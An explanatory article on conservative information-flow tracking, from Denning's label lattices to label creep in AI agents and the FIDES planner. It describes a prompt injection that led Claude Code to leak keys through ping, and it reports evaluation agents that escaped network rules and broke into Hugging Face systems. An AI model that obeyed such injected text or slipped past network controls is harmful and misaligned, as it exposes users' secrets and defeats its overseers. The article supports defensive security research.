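# Over-approximation in security analysis and when conservative tracking becomes unusable for AI agents

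## What over-approximation is and why security tools rely on it

Over-approximation means analysing a program, or any other system that handles information, as if every behaviour that might occur does occur. Security tools use it to check, for example, whether a password can end up in a log file or whether text from a stranger's web page can change what a program does next. Such a tool catches every leak of the kind it checks for, but it also rejects some programs that leak nothing. Much of the theory dates from the 1970s, when researchers wanted one computer to hold classified and unclassified files and keep them apart. Security researchers have since applied over-approximation to AI agents, where its drawbacks are disputed.

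Three lines are enough to show the problem:

```
if secret = 1 then public := 1 else public := 0
public := 0
output public
```

The output is 0 whatever the secret is, because line 2 overwrites the result of line 1. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) discuss nearly the same program in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of work, and note that a typical security type system rejects it. A security type system is a compiler check that attaches a secrecy level to every variable. It checks the program piece by piece, and rejects this one because line 1 assigns to a public variable only for certain values of the secret. It doesn't take into account that line 2 overwrites the result. A more precise analysis, which Sabelfeld and Myers credit to Clark and colleagues, accepts the program.

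The rejection is a false alarm, meaning a warning or a block where nothing harmful would have happened. The opposite error is a missed violation, where the tool accepts a program that does leak. A tool is sound if it misses no violation of a stated property within its stated assumptions. A tool can therefore be sound about the values a program prints and still ignore how long the program runs. Sabelfeld and Myers list running time and power consumption among the channels through which secrets can leak.

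In logic, a proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. People apply this definition to program analysis in two incompatible ways. If they treat a tool's output as a proof that the program is safe, a sound tool is one that misses no violation. Part of the bug-finding literature instead treats the output as a proof that a bug exists, so a sound tool raises no false alarms but may miss many bugs. Here, "sound" always means that the tool misses no violation.

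### Why no tool avoids both errors

A cleverer tool would accept the three-line program. It could not get every program right, though, and the argument is short. Take any program P that has no access to the secret, and put a leak after it:

```
run P
public := secret
```

This program leaks exactly when P finishes, because if P runs forever, the program never reaches its second line. A tool that always stopped with the correct verdict could therefore be used to determine whether an arbitrary program P halts, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do. Denning and Denning gave an argument of this type for information flow in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977).

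Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide it for every program. The proof uses the same trick. Suppose the program that runs forever lacks the property and some program Q has it. (If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Then "run P, throw away the result, run Q" has the property exactly when P halts, so a procedure that decided the property would also decide halting.

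A designer who wants to handle general programs therefore has to accept missed violations, false alarms, or a tool that sometimes never answers. Monitoring the program as it runs does not avoid the problem. Denning and Denning cite a result by Jones and Lipton that no mechanism can reject exactly the insecure executions. But Rice's theorem does not determine how common the errors are, so a tool could still be right about nearly every program people actually write. The theorem also does not apply to restricted languages in which every program has finitely many states.

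Denning and Denning chose to accept false alarms. They replaced the question of whether any execution causes a forbidden flow with the question of whether the program's text specifies one, which a compiler can answer while it parses. The loss shows up in programs such as this:

```
if x = 0 then
    if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

No execution copies z into y, because x cannot be both zero and nonzero. Their mechanism still rejects the program if the policy forbids z from flowing to y. This strictness let them prove that the mechanism certifies only secure programs, but it also makes the mechanism reject some secure programs, including this one.

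In ordinary debugging, a tool that finds half the bugs has done half the work. Security tools accept false alarms to avoid missing real flows, because an attacker picks the inputs and can look for the one flow that a tool missed. People can also run code that they have not read and do not trust if a sound tool accepts it. For this reason, Denning and Denning wanted to show that a program could not make supposedly nonconfidential results depend on confidential data. Whether the rate of false alarms stays tolerable is an empirical question.

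### Labels and the conservative merge

To track information, a tool labels each piece of data with who may read it or how far to trust its source. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set out the rules for these labels. In the simplest case, the labels are ranked, such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, and information may only move up. Denning also considers a system with medical, financial and criminal records, where each label is a set of these categories and data may flow only to places whose label includes all of its own categories. Neither "medical" nor "financial" ranks above the other, and a document that draws on both gets a label that ranks above both.

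In Denning's notation, A → B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. The relation has to be transitive. If A → B and B → C held but A → C did not, a program could get around the ban by copying in two steps. An operator ⊕ gives the label of a combination, and it has to satisfy two conditions:

- A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B, so the combined label is at least as restrictive as each input's;
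- if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C, so it is no more restrictive than it has to be.

These conditions, together with a finite set of labels and a lowest label, make the labels a lattice, an ordering in which any two elements have a unique least upper bound. The conservative merge gives a value computed as f(a₁, …, aₙ) the label a₁ ⊕ … ⊕ aₙ, where aᵢ also denotes the label of the input aᵢ.

The label side does not include f because Denning assumed the same operator for every function. A salary multiplied by zero therefore still carries the salary's label, although the answer is 0 for everyone. The label over-approximates because it depends on what went into the calculation, regardless of what came out. Denning wanted the combined label to cover each input because it would be incoherent to allow c := a + b but forbid c := a, when anyone could set b to zero.

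Labels that list readers make the effect easy to see. Suppose A, B and C may read a salary table, B, C and D may read a set of performance reviews, and someone writes a summary from both. A has no right to the reviews, which the summary might reveal, so A may not read it. D has no right to the salaries, so D may not either. That leaves

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Merging labels intersects their reader sets, so the set of allowed readers can only stay the same or shrink. Adding a third source that only A and D may read would leave nobody allowed to read the summary. If the writer opened the reviews but used nothing from them, A's exclusion is a false alarm.

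*Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) describes a case that ends in such an empty set. Bob sends his tax data to a program that also uses its maker's proprietary database. Only Bob may read the tax data and only the maker may read the database, so no one may read the intermediate results until the maker releases the finished form. The model's labels store each owner's list of readers separately, not just the intersection, so that each owner can later relax its own list but no one else's.

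Operating systems have applied the same rule to whole files and windows. *The IX Multilevel-Secure UNIX System* (McIlroy and Reeds, 1992) describes a research version of UNIX that classified outputs as highly as the inputs behind them, and even its most privileged user could not subvert the system. Oracle's *Information Label Adjudication* documents a commercial counterpart that computes a single label whenever a user merges two files or parts of a window.

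Trust labels work the same way in reverse, so combining trusted data with untrusted data produces an untrusted result. *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference (Technical Report)* (Ren, Acay and Myers, 2025) states the standard rule for secrecy and trust, which is that the result of a computation is more secret and less trusted than its inputs.

### Flows, noninterference and label creep

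An explicit flow passes information by copying or computing with a value:

```
x := secret * 2
public := x
```

An implicit flow passes it through which branch the program took:

```
public := 0
if secret = 1 then public := 1
```

Denning drew this distinction in 1976 with an example much like the one above. When the secret is 0, the assignment on the second line never happens, yet anyone who sees 0 in the public variable learns that the secret is not 1. A tool that monitors the running program has no operation to intercept. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that this is because confidentiality is a property of all the runs a program could have, and a monitor observes only one. To stay sound, the monitor has to raise the label of everything the untaken branch might have changed.

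Counting implicit flows causes additional false alarms. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) gives the example of a call to eval, a function that runs text as code. If an attacker can influence whether the call happens but not the text, strict tracking still reports a flow from the attacker to eval. Plain taint tracking reports no flow because it follows only the data itself from source to sensitive operation.

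The property that all this machinery protects is noninterference: secret inputs have no effect at all on public outputs. A program that satisfies it may do what it likes with secrets internally:

```
secret := secret + 1
public := 7
```

Sabelfeld and Myers define it by comparing pairs of runs. Write s ₌ₗ s′ when two starting states agree on all public values, and C(s) ≈ₗ C(s′) when an observer who sees only public values cannot tell the two results apart. A program C is secure if

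s ₌ₗ s′ implies C(s) ≈ₗ C(s′), for all s and s′.

For trust, noninterference means that untrusted inputs do not affect trusted outputs. The three-line program at the start is secure by this definition, but the check rejects it. Noninterference is undecidable, so the check tests for a stricter property, which the program fails.

Label creep is what happens when restrictive labels build up until they block ordinary operations:

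```
x := read(salaries)
send(42, public_channel)
```

Some systems keep a single label for the whole computation and raise it at every read. In such a system, a program that reads a salary can't then write the number 42 to a less sensitive location, even though 42 has nothing to do with anyone's salary. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015), which gives this example, describes label creep as the label rising until the computation can no longer do anything useful. One remedy it describes is to run the sensitive part as a separate sub-computation, so that the label rises only while that part runs.

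The origin of the term "label creep" is unclear. Sabelfeld and Myers treated it as established in 2003, and they cited Denning's 1982 textbook, *Cryptography and Data Security*, for the observation that creep makes run-time labelling too restrictive for general use. Denning's 1976 paper had already described the mechanism in systems that never lower an object's label, even after a program has replaced its contents with harmless data. In the JavaScript study, creep rose steadily during the run for most of the benchmark programs, even though the monitor could also lower a variable's label. Stricter monitoring produced more creep.

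Checking a program before it runs helps with one source of label creep. A compiler can examine both branches of an if statement that depends on a secret. It can then lower the label when the statement ends, because the program reaches the next line whatever the secret was. A run-time monitor that lowered the label without knowing about the other branch could leak information about the secret.

Even perfect tracking would leave a difficulty, which is that useful programs often need to reveal something. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a password check:

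```
ok := (guess = password)
output declassify(ok)
```

The answer depends on the secret password, so the program violates noninterference, and a login screen that never revealed the answer would be useless. Declassification is a deliberate exception that makes secret data releasable. Encryption needs one too, since the point of encrypting a message is to send the result over a public line. The counterpart for trust is endorsement, by which a program accepts untrusted data after a check:

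```
n := quantity_from_web_form
if 1 ≤ n ≤ 10 then order(endorse(n))
```

Ren and colleagues call noninterference "too restrictive in practice" for this reason, and Myers and Liskov observe that every practical system for controlling information flow includes some way to weaken it.

### Where AI agents come in

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model receives a request in ordinary language and responds with a tool call, which asks for an action such as reading a file, sending an email or running a shell command. It receives the result as text and continues until the task is done. An attacker can exploit this loop through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in data the agent will read, in the hope that the model follows them.

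*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven attacks on real agents, including one on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The attacker put instructions in a code file for the agent to read secret access keys from the developer's machine and then run ping, a harmless-looking network command, with the keys built into the address. Looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but by mistake it did not ask before running ping.

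In the terms above, untrusted text flowed into the choice of a tool call and secret data flowed out to the network, and a tracker could have stopped the command based on either label. Computing the labels is the hard part. A program's code shows which variables depend on which others. A language model takes in the user's request, the code file and the keys as a single stream of text, and no line of code shows which words led to which tool call, so a sound tracker outside the model has to treat all of them as influences on each call.

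## How conservative labels spread through an AI agent

Treating everything in a conversation as an influence on every tool call takes only a few lines of code. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) starts from the simplest kind of agent loop, in which the model receives the whole conversation on every turn, including all earlier tool calls and their results. In this loop, the model alone acts as the planner, the part of the agent that decides which tool to call next.

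### The agent loop with labels

To this loop they add one label for the whole conversation. The label is a pair made up of the set of people who may read the conversation and a trust level. Condensed, and with ⊕ for the conservative merge, their algorithms come to this:

```
history := user's request
label   := (everyone, trusted)
repeat
    reply := model(history)          -- reply gets the label
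    if reply is a final answer then return reply
    if policy allows (reply, label) then
        result  := run the tool call
        label   := label ⊕ label(result)
        history := history + reply + result
    else block the call
```

The user's request normally starts out trusted and public. Each tool result has a label that depends on what the tool read, and the agent loop merges that label into the conversation's. The model's next reply inherits the merged label, and so does every tool-call argument in it. The recipient, subject and text of an email all get the same label, even if the user typed the recipient's address.

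Labels can also persist after a conversation ends. When a tool writes to a calendar or a file, the agent loop puts the call's label on everything the tool may have written. A later session that reads any of this data inherits the label.

The system checks a policy before each tool call, and Costa and colleagues give two examples. The trust policy covers consequential actions, which are tool calls with effects that matter outside the agent, such as sending, paying or deleting. It allows such a call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The secrecy policy allows a call to send data only to people in the data's reader set. On its own, this policy would not stop a prompt injection from steering the agent, but it would limit what data the attacker could extract. A forbidden call ends the run in the formal version, but in the experiments the agent was told the call was blocked and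 could try something else.

When a tool reads and sends data in a single call, the check has to use the label that the conversation would have after the read. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), which describes a permission system for agents, gives the example of a tool that opens a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside address. A check against the conversation's current label would pass, because the agent has not read the ledger yet.

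Although the loop is strict enough to count every message as an influence on what the model writes, it doesn't track what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of tools. Suppose an agent reads a personnel file and then refreshes a public web page only if the file mentions a disciplinary case. The secrecy policy allows the refresh because it sends no data, yet anyone who notices it learns something about the file. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave out such implicit flows. They prove explicit secrecy, a property that rules out only direct flows of secret data. They argue that full noninterference would come close to forbidding every publicly visible call after any confidential read.

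*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proves a probabilistic form of noninterference for a small language of agent programs, makes the same point about their guarantee. It adds that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because control flow can then leak secrets efficiently. The label creep described below therefore arises even though the tracker ignores implicit flows of secrets.

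Developers can already use this loop. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The toolkit hides untrusted text from the planner by default. If a developer turns that off and an untrusted bug report enters the conversation, "the rest of the run is untrusted", in the announcement's words, unless the developer explicitly drops the report. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental version for GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent that runs in a terminal, which also keeps a single label for the whole context and updates it after every tool result.

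Someone still has to label the sources. According to Microsoft's documentation, Agent Framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public unless the developer changes the defaults. These defaults therefore cause false alarms when a developer forgets to label a reliable source, and missed leaks when the unlabelled source is secret.

### Why the model call is the hard case

Most of the loop is ordinary bookkeeping. The expensive assumption is that the model's reply depends on the entire history. With an ordinary function, a tracker can often do better:

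```
function compose(file, page, time)
    return "The meeting is at " + time
```

A tracker that follows this code can determine that the result uses `time` but not `file` or `page`, so it can leave the labels of `file` and `page` off the result. A language model runs the same arithmetic for every request, so a tracker can't rule out any inputs by following its code. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026), a project page on tracking information through language models, points out that any input token (a word or word fragment) can influence any output token.

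*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists label propagation through language models as an open problem, and adds that someone has to decide which pieces of text get separate labels. Dividing text by message or by the web address it came from is practical. However, finer labels don't help much in the basic loop, because the model call merges them.

Conservative tracking assumes that every input to a model call affects the output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined model calls in ordinary open-source programs, where a developer writes a prompt with gaps and the program fills them with values such as a user's question or a retrieved document. Across 2,103 groups of related repositories, 12–14% of the filled gaps had no effect that a reader could find in the output, because the model ignored the value, lacked the context to use it, or refused the request. The researchers reconstructed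 the values from the surrounding code rather than recording them from production traffic.

On those numbers, the conservative merge is right about seven times in eight, even though it uses no information about the model. But developers put values into a prompt for the model to use, whereas an agent's conversation also contains whatever the agent read for earlier steps, so a larger share of it probably goes unused. In an agent loop, an unneeded label on one reply also stays in the conversation and reaches every later reply.

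Searching the output for text copied from a labelled source misses some flows. Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, lists the reasons: a model can reword the source, the source can affect a decision without any of its words appearing in the output, and its influence can return in a later session through the agent's memory. Looking inside the model and dropping the inputs that receive little attention also fails. Xu and colleagues prove that an input can receive very little attention and still decide the output, and that a model can attend heavily to an input without using it.

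### One session, step by step

Suppose an office has three people, A, B and C. A gives an agent three unrelated errands: check B's personnel file to see how much leave B has left, look up a restaurant's opening hours on the web, and tell C that Monday's meeting is at 3 pm. Only A and B may read the file. Anyone may read the web page, but a stranger wrote it.

| Step | Label of the new data | Conversation's label afterwards |
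| --- | --- | --- |
| A gives the request | {A, B, C}, trusted | {A, B, C}, trusted |
| Agent reads the personnel file | {A, B}, trusted | {A, B}, trusted |
| Agent reads the web page | {A, B, C}, untrusted | {A, B}, untrusted |
| Agent tries to message C | inherits {A, B}, untrusted | unchanged, because the policy blocks the call |

The message says "Monday's meeting is at 3 pm" and uses nothing from the file or the page, but both policies block it. The secrecy policy blocks it because C is not in {A, B}, and the trust policy blocks it because sending is a consequential action and the conversation is untrusted. Reading either the personnel file or the web page would have been enough to get the message blocked.

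The order of the errands also matters. The agent could do the three errands in six different orders, and the message gets through only in the two where it comes first. In the other four, the same message to the same person is blocked. A did not say in the request that the order mattered.

A tracker that checks only labels cannot distinguish this harmless message from one that leaks information. The web page might have contained an instruction to write "3 pm" if B had more than ten days of leave left and "4 pm" otherwise. The agent would then have sent C exactly the same sentence, but it would have revealed something about B's file. To allow the harmless message, the tracker would need evidence about what information the model used to write it.

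The example is also somewhat lenient, because it lets the agent fetch a web page after opening the file. Fetching a page sends an address to an outside server, and an attacker can hide data in an address, as in the `ping` attack on Claude Code. Microsoft suggests allowing a read-only tool that contacts the outside world to run only if all its arguments are public. That rule would have blocked the fetch, stopping the agent one errand earlier.

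One of Microsoft's sample policies is looser. It allows a message if the conversation is trusted or if every recipient may read the content, and otherwise requires the user's approval. Under that policy, the agent could have messaged C after reading only the file. It would have needed A's approval once it had also read the web page.

Microsoft's own example of a reader-set conflict involves real secrets. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. An email from Priya previews the quarterly sales, and Marco, who has also written, is not allowed to see those figures yet. After reading both emails, the agent writes a reply with the label

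{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so it may not send the reply to Marco without asking. This stops the sales figures from reaching him. It would equally stop a reply that only told him where to find the printer paper.

### Labels only tighten

The conversation's label changed twice in the session, becoming more restrictive each time. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading can never make the label less restrictive, and that it can make the label more restrictive only a limited number of times.

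Let U be the set of users and T the set of trust levels, ranked from 0 for the least trusted to |T| − 1 for the most trusted. A label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of permitted readers and t is the trust level. Merging in new data with the label (R′, t′) gives

(R, t) ⊕ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

An intersection cannot add a reader, and a minimum cannot raise the trust level, so the label either stays the same or tightens. To count the steps, give each label the score

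φ(R, t) = |R| + rank(t).

Every strict tightening removes at least one reader or lowers the trust level by at least one rank, so it lowers the score by at least 1. The score starts at |U| + |T| − 1 or less, and it can't go below 0. A conversation therefore has at most |U| + |T| − 1 strict tightenings. After the last one, the label stays the same no matter how much more the agent reads.

With three users and two trust levels, the bound is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The session above starts with a score of 3 + 1 = 4. The score drops to 3 after the personnel file and to 2 after the web page. Two more strict steps are possible, one removing B and one removing A, after which nobody may read anything the agent writes.

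The bound is only a loose guide to when trouble starts. In a company with 1,000 employees and two trust levels, it allows 1,001 steps, but an agent can lose 998 of its permitted recipients in its first tool call by reading a file that only two people may read. The theorem does show that there is a floor, and that an agent working long enough on mixed material will tend to drift towards it.

A second result is that an agent cannot clear a block by reading more. If C is missing from R, it is also missing from R ∩ R′ for any R′, and if the trust level is too low, taking a minimum won't raise it. This is awkward because language models often look for more information when a step fails, and here each extra read either leaves the labels unchanged or makes them more restrictive.

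Kravchenko and colleagues identify changes that could help. Someone with authority can approve a single call. An approved procedure, such as one that removes personal details, can also give the data a new label. The agent can avoid the problem beforehand by doing the risky read in an isolated branch, so that the main conversation never picks up the label.

### Several agents with separate labels

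A single label can affect much of a long task. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, and exactly one of them, equally likely to be any of the 20, reads something sensitive. That call and all later ones carry the restrictive label, which makes 10.5 calls on average, or 52.5% of the task. With four sensitive calls at random positions, the average rises to 84%, because the first of the four tends to come early.

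Dividing the work among several agents should reduce this spread, since each agent keeps its own conversation and its own label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps, using a simulator they built for *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In the simulator, a task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the output of others, and each call belongs to one agent. Labels are either high or low. An agent becomes high when one of its tools returns sensitive data or when it handles a message from a high agent. It then stays high, because the simulator has no declassification.

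Their loss measure is

loss = (tool calls that introduce a high label or run under one) / (all tool calls).

They compared nine fixed communication networks:

- a mesh, where every agent can message every other;
- a ring;
- a star, where all messages go through a central orchestrator;
- a hierarchy with two managers and a supervisor;
- five random networks of differing density.

The baseline was an ideal network for each task, with a direct link wherever one agent needed another's output and no other links. "Excess loss" is the loss above this baseline. The main experiment used 1,000 random tasks of 20 calls each, five working agents and ten million simulated runs per network.

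The mesh did as well as the ideal network. With four sensitive calls per task, the excess loss was about 3 percentage points for the ring, 4 for the hierarchy and 5 for the star. The gap arises because agents without a direct link send messages through other agents, and every agent on the way picks up the label and keeps it. The orchestrator in a star handles nearly everything, so it picks up the high label early and passes it on.

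Across the nine networks, loss had a rank correlation of −0.96 with density (the share of possible links that exist) and up to 0.87 with the average number of hops between two agents. These correlations are strong, but the sample is small, and the simulator's rules make their direction almost inevitable, because if relaying spreads labels, networks that need less relaying will spread them less. The simulated agents also send only the messages that the task requires. Real agents with more links might send more messages, in which case a dense network could spread labels faster.

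The loss also fell as the number of working agents rose from 5 to 20, with ten sensitive calls per task. But in a mesh, that increase raises the number of links someone has to monitor from 10 to 190. The sparser designs avoid most of that growth, but in the ring, star and hierarchy the excess loss mostly increased as agents were added.

Grouping the sensitive tools also reduced the loss in every network. An organisation might do this by giving all its banking tools to one agent, so that the other agents never handle financial data. Grouping helped the sparse networks less than the ideal one, which widened the gap between them.

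None of these changes removed the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't remove it without some form of declassification. That conclusion follows partly from how they count. They count a call that reads sensitive data as lost even if the user asked for it, so when ten of 20 calls are sensitive, no design can reduce the loss below 50%. They also count every call that carries a high label, whether or not a policy would block it, though some of these calls, such as one that saves a note to a private folder, may be acceptable. The figures are best read as a measure of how far labels spread, and the number of failed tasks could be much lower.

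The simulation did not run a language model, which made ten million runs per network feasible. But this also meant that no agent made a mistake, opened a file it didn't need or found another way to finish after being blocked. The researchers plan to measure real agents next.

Costa and colleagues did run language models, though only with single agents. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks for testing prompt injection, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model. Turning on the policy checks in the basic loop, with no attack under way, changed the share of completed tasks as follows:

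| Tasks | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% |

The travel agent read untrusted text like the others, and the labels spread there too. This did not hurt the user, because the policy let many of the agent's tools run in an untrusted conversation as long as no secrets leaked, and none did.

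## The case for keeping the guarantee

Some security researchers would keep the tracking strict and get rid of the false alarms by other means, even though Costa and colleagues measured a drop in completed tasks. Their reason is that an attacker who knows a defence usually works will look for the cases where it doesn't.

### Why a high success rate is not enough

Suppose a filter catches 99% of injected instructions, and each new attempt has the same independent 1% chance of getting through. After n attempts, the attacker has succeeded at least once with probability

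1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 500. A real attacker can do better than this by trying out different wordings in private, keeping one that works and posting it where many agents will read it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that train a model to resist attacks or try to detect them. It notes that researchers spent years trying to make image classifiers resist manipulated pictures, and attackers repeatedly defeated these defences. Attackers have since got past language models trained to ignore instructions inside marked-off data, and detectors built to spot such instructions. The paper recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program, and checking its actions from outside. Training the model to resist attacks still helps, but security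 should not depend on it alone.

A fixed rule is also easier to tighten safely. If an administrator removes an action from the permitted set and changes nothing else, everything the old rule blocked stays blocked. A model retrained to be stricter may allow actions it blocked before.

Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare policy checks with Tool Filter, a defence that usually works. With Tool Filter, the model decides at the start which tools a task needs and loses access to the rest. 152 injections succeeded against an undefended agent, 20 against the agent with Tool Filter, and none against the agent with policy checks. Tool Filter stopped 87% of the attacks that had worked, but an attacker could keep using the other 20.

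The guarantee holds only where the checks cover every route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines an incident in which OpenAI ran agents in internal evaluations with some of the models' safeguards turned off. Network rules blocked the agents from connecting to the internet directly, but they got out through a shared service for downloading software packages and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper attributes this to incomplete checks rather than to a failure of the principle. That is a fair explanation, but the paper also accepts that complete coverage is hard to build when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

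People who want to keep the guarantee accept that false alarms are a real problem. They propose making the analysis more precise while keeping it sound, and the best evidence that this can work comes from aircraft software.

### Astrée and the Airbus flight software

Astrée analyses C programs that control aircraft and similar machines. It looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, writing past the end of an array or computing a number too large to store. No attacker is involved, but its designers faced the same choice between missed errors and false alarms. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007; first presented in 2003) estimates that if 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, engineers would need several person-years to prove by hand that no error was possible.

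Astrée works out which sets of values a program's variables could hold. An abstract domain is a kind of set that the analyser can describe, and the simplest is the interval, such as "x is between 0 and 16". Suppose that S is the set of values that really occur, and that two domains describe it by the larger sets A and B. Then

S ⊆ A and S ⊆ B together imply S ⊆ A ∩ B.

The overlap between A and B contains every real value and is often much smaller than either set. Specialists can therefore add another sound domain to remove false alarms without making the analyser miss an error.

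Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, give an example in which intervals fail. The program lets its output Y follow an input X, but limits how far Y may move in one step:

```
loop forever
    X := new input             -- between -128 and 128
    D := largest allowed step  -- between 0 and 16
    S := Y                     -- the previous output
    R := X - S
    Y := X
    if R <= -D then Y := S - D
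    else if R >= D then Y := S + D
```

Y always stays between −128 and 128, but an analyser that uses only intervals can't prove it. Given an upper bound of M on S, it computes an upper bound of M + 16 on S + D, so its bound on Y grows by 16 on every pass and it eventually warns of an overflow.

The octagon domain also keeps bounds on sums and differences of two variables. Since R + S equals X, the analyser derives R + S ≤ 128. The program adds D only when R ≥ D, and D is never negative, so in that branch R ≥ 0 and S ≤ 128. So Y = S + D ≤ 128 + 16 = 144, and any bound of 144 or more stays valid on every later pass. Astrée uses 261 because it takes bounds from a preset list. This bound is about twice the true maximum, but it is enough to rule out an overflow.

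Digital filters, which smooth sensor readings, needed a different shape. Each pass of such a filter rotates a pair of stored values slightly and shrinks it. When a box or an octagon turns, some corner always sticks out of the old outline, so the analyser never reaches a stable bound. An ellipse of the right proportions stays inside its old outline. For Astrée, people devised the ellipse and the algorithms for handling it. Cousot and colleagues point out that a procedure that refined the analyser automatically from failed examples would have had to generate both.

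To find the domains they needed, Blanchet and colleagues started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so in principle every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms to their causes, improved the analyser and ran it again. A single improvement often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms, because the same code patterns recurred throughout the program. On their main program of 132,000 lines, false alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions.

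The more precise analysis also had to run in a practical amount of time. The program had about 10,000 global variables, too many to compare every pair, so Astrée applied the octagon domain to roughly 2,600 groups of about four variables each. Only 400 of the groups improved the result. Using only those groups in later runs cut the analysis time from 100 minutes to 40.

By 2005, Cousot and colleagues had reported no false alarms on programs of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000 lines. Analyzing the largest took just under 12 hours. According to the project's own page, École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the first program analyzed without false alarms was the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340.

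Airbus engineers got similar results when they ran the tool themselves. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe a program of about 200,000 lines that gave 467 alarms on the first run. Many came from one recurring function, and the engineers could not remove them until Astrée's developers added an option that brought the count to 327. The engineers then annotated another widely used function so that Astrée would analyse each of its cases separately, which left 11 alarms. One of the 11 was a real error. The program tested two hardware registers and then divided by their sum, but the registers could change between the test and the division. The engineers eventually reduced the count to zero.

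*AstréeA*, a paper on a successor to the tool, treats this record as disproof of the claim that sound analysers raise too many false alarms to be useful. The record does disprove the general claim, but its relevance to agents depends on how much of the success came from the kind of program analysed. The Airbus account suggests that much of it did.

### FIDES: hiding data from the planner

FIDES, a planner that Costa and colleagues built for agents, avoids raising the conversation's label. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, the agent loop stores the data under a name such as `#emails` and gives the planner only the name. The planner can pass the name to another tool, and the loop fills in the contents and their label just before the call.

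As a result, the parts of a single call can have different labels. For example, the planner can choose the tool and recipient in a trusted conversation while the message comes from an untrusted source. The basic loop can't distinguish these parts because it has only one label.

Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. FIDES uses a second, quarantined model for this, an idea the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The quarantined model has no tools. It receives a question and some stored data, and its answer goes into a new variable with the combined label.

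Take the request "summarise my top three emails and send the summary to a colleague". In the basic loop, the policy blocks the message. Storing the emails in a variable doesn't help if the planner has to open them to write the summary. With the quarantined model, the task takes three calls:

```
#emails  := read_emails(3)
#summary := ask_quarantined("Summarise these emails", #emails)
send_message(to = colleague, message = #summary)
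```

The planner never sees the emails or the summary, so the conversation stays trusted and the message goes out. An injected instruction in one of the emails can't add a fourth call or change the recipient. It can still spoil the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty one. A stricter policy that also required the message to be trusted would prevent this but block the task.

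This example works because the planner can choose all three calls without knowing what the emails say. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent. Let D be the possible starting states of the user's data, and let T(d) be the set of call sequences, each with its final reply, that solve the task in state d. The task is data-independent if

⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

meaning that at least one sequence solves the task in every state. Otherwise, it is data-dependent. "Check my top three emails for a meeting request, and create a calendar event if there is one" is data-dependent, because the right sequence includes a calendar call for some inboxes and not for others.

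FIDES can handle this second request by restricting the form of the quarantined model's answer. The planner asks whether there is a meeting request and allows only yes or no. If the planner reads the answer and it is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable and passes them to the calendar. The label records that the planner has seen one untrusted yes-or-no value, and a policy can allow that. An attacker who controls the emails also controls the answer, but can't fit an instruction into it. A choice from a fixed list of eight options would carry three bits instead of one, while free text has no such limit.

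If the planner needs more than this, it can open a variable completely. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, as in the basic loop.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on all 97 AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o. They left out the restricted answers, which they considered unnecessary for most of the tasks. They hid only untrusted data and relied on the policies to protect secret data. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

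| Tasks | Basic loop, with checks | FIDES, without checks | FIDES, with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

With policy checks on, FIDES did better than the basic loop on every set of tasks except travel, where the checks had not hurt the basic loop's performance. Averaged over the four sets, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, against 42% for the basic loop with checks and 84% without them. FIDES recovered only about a fifth of the drop caused by the checks.

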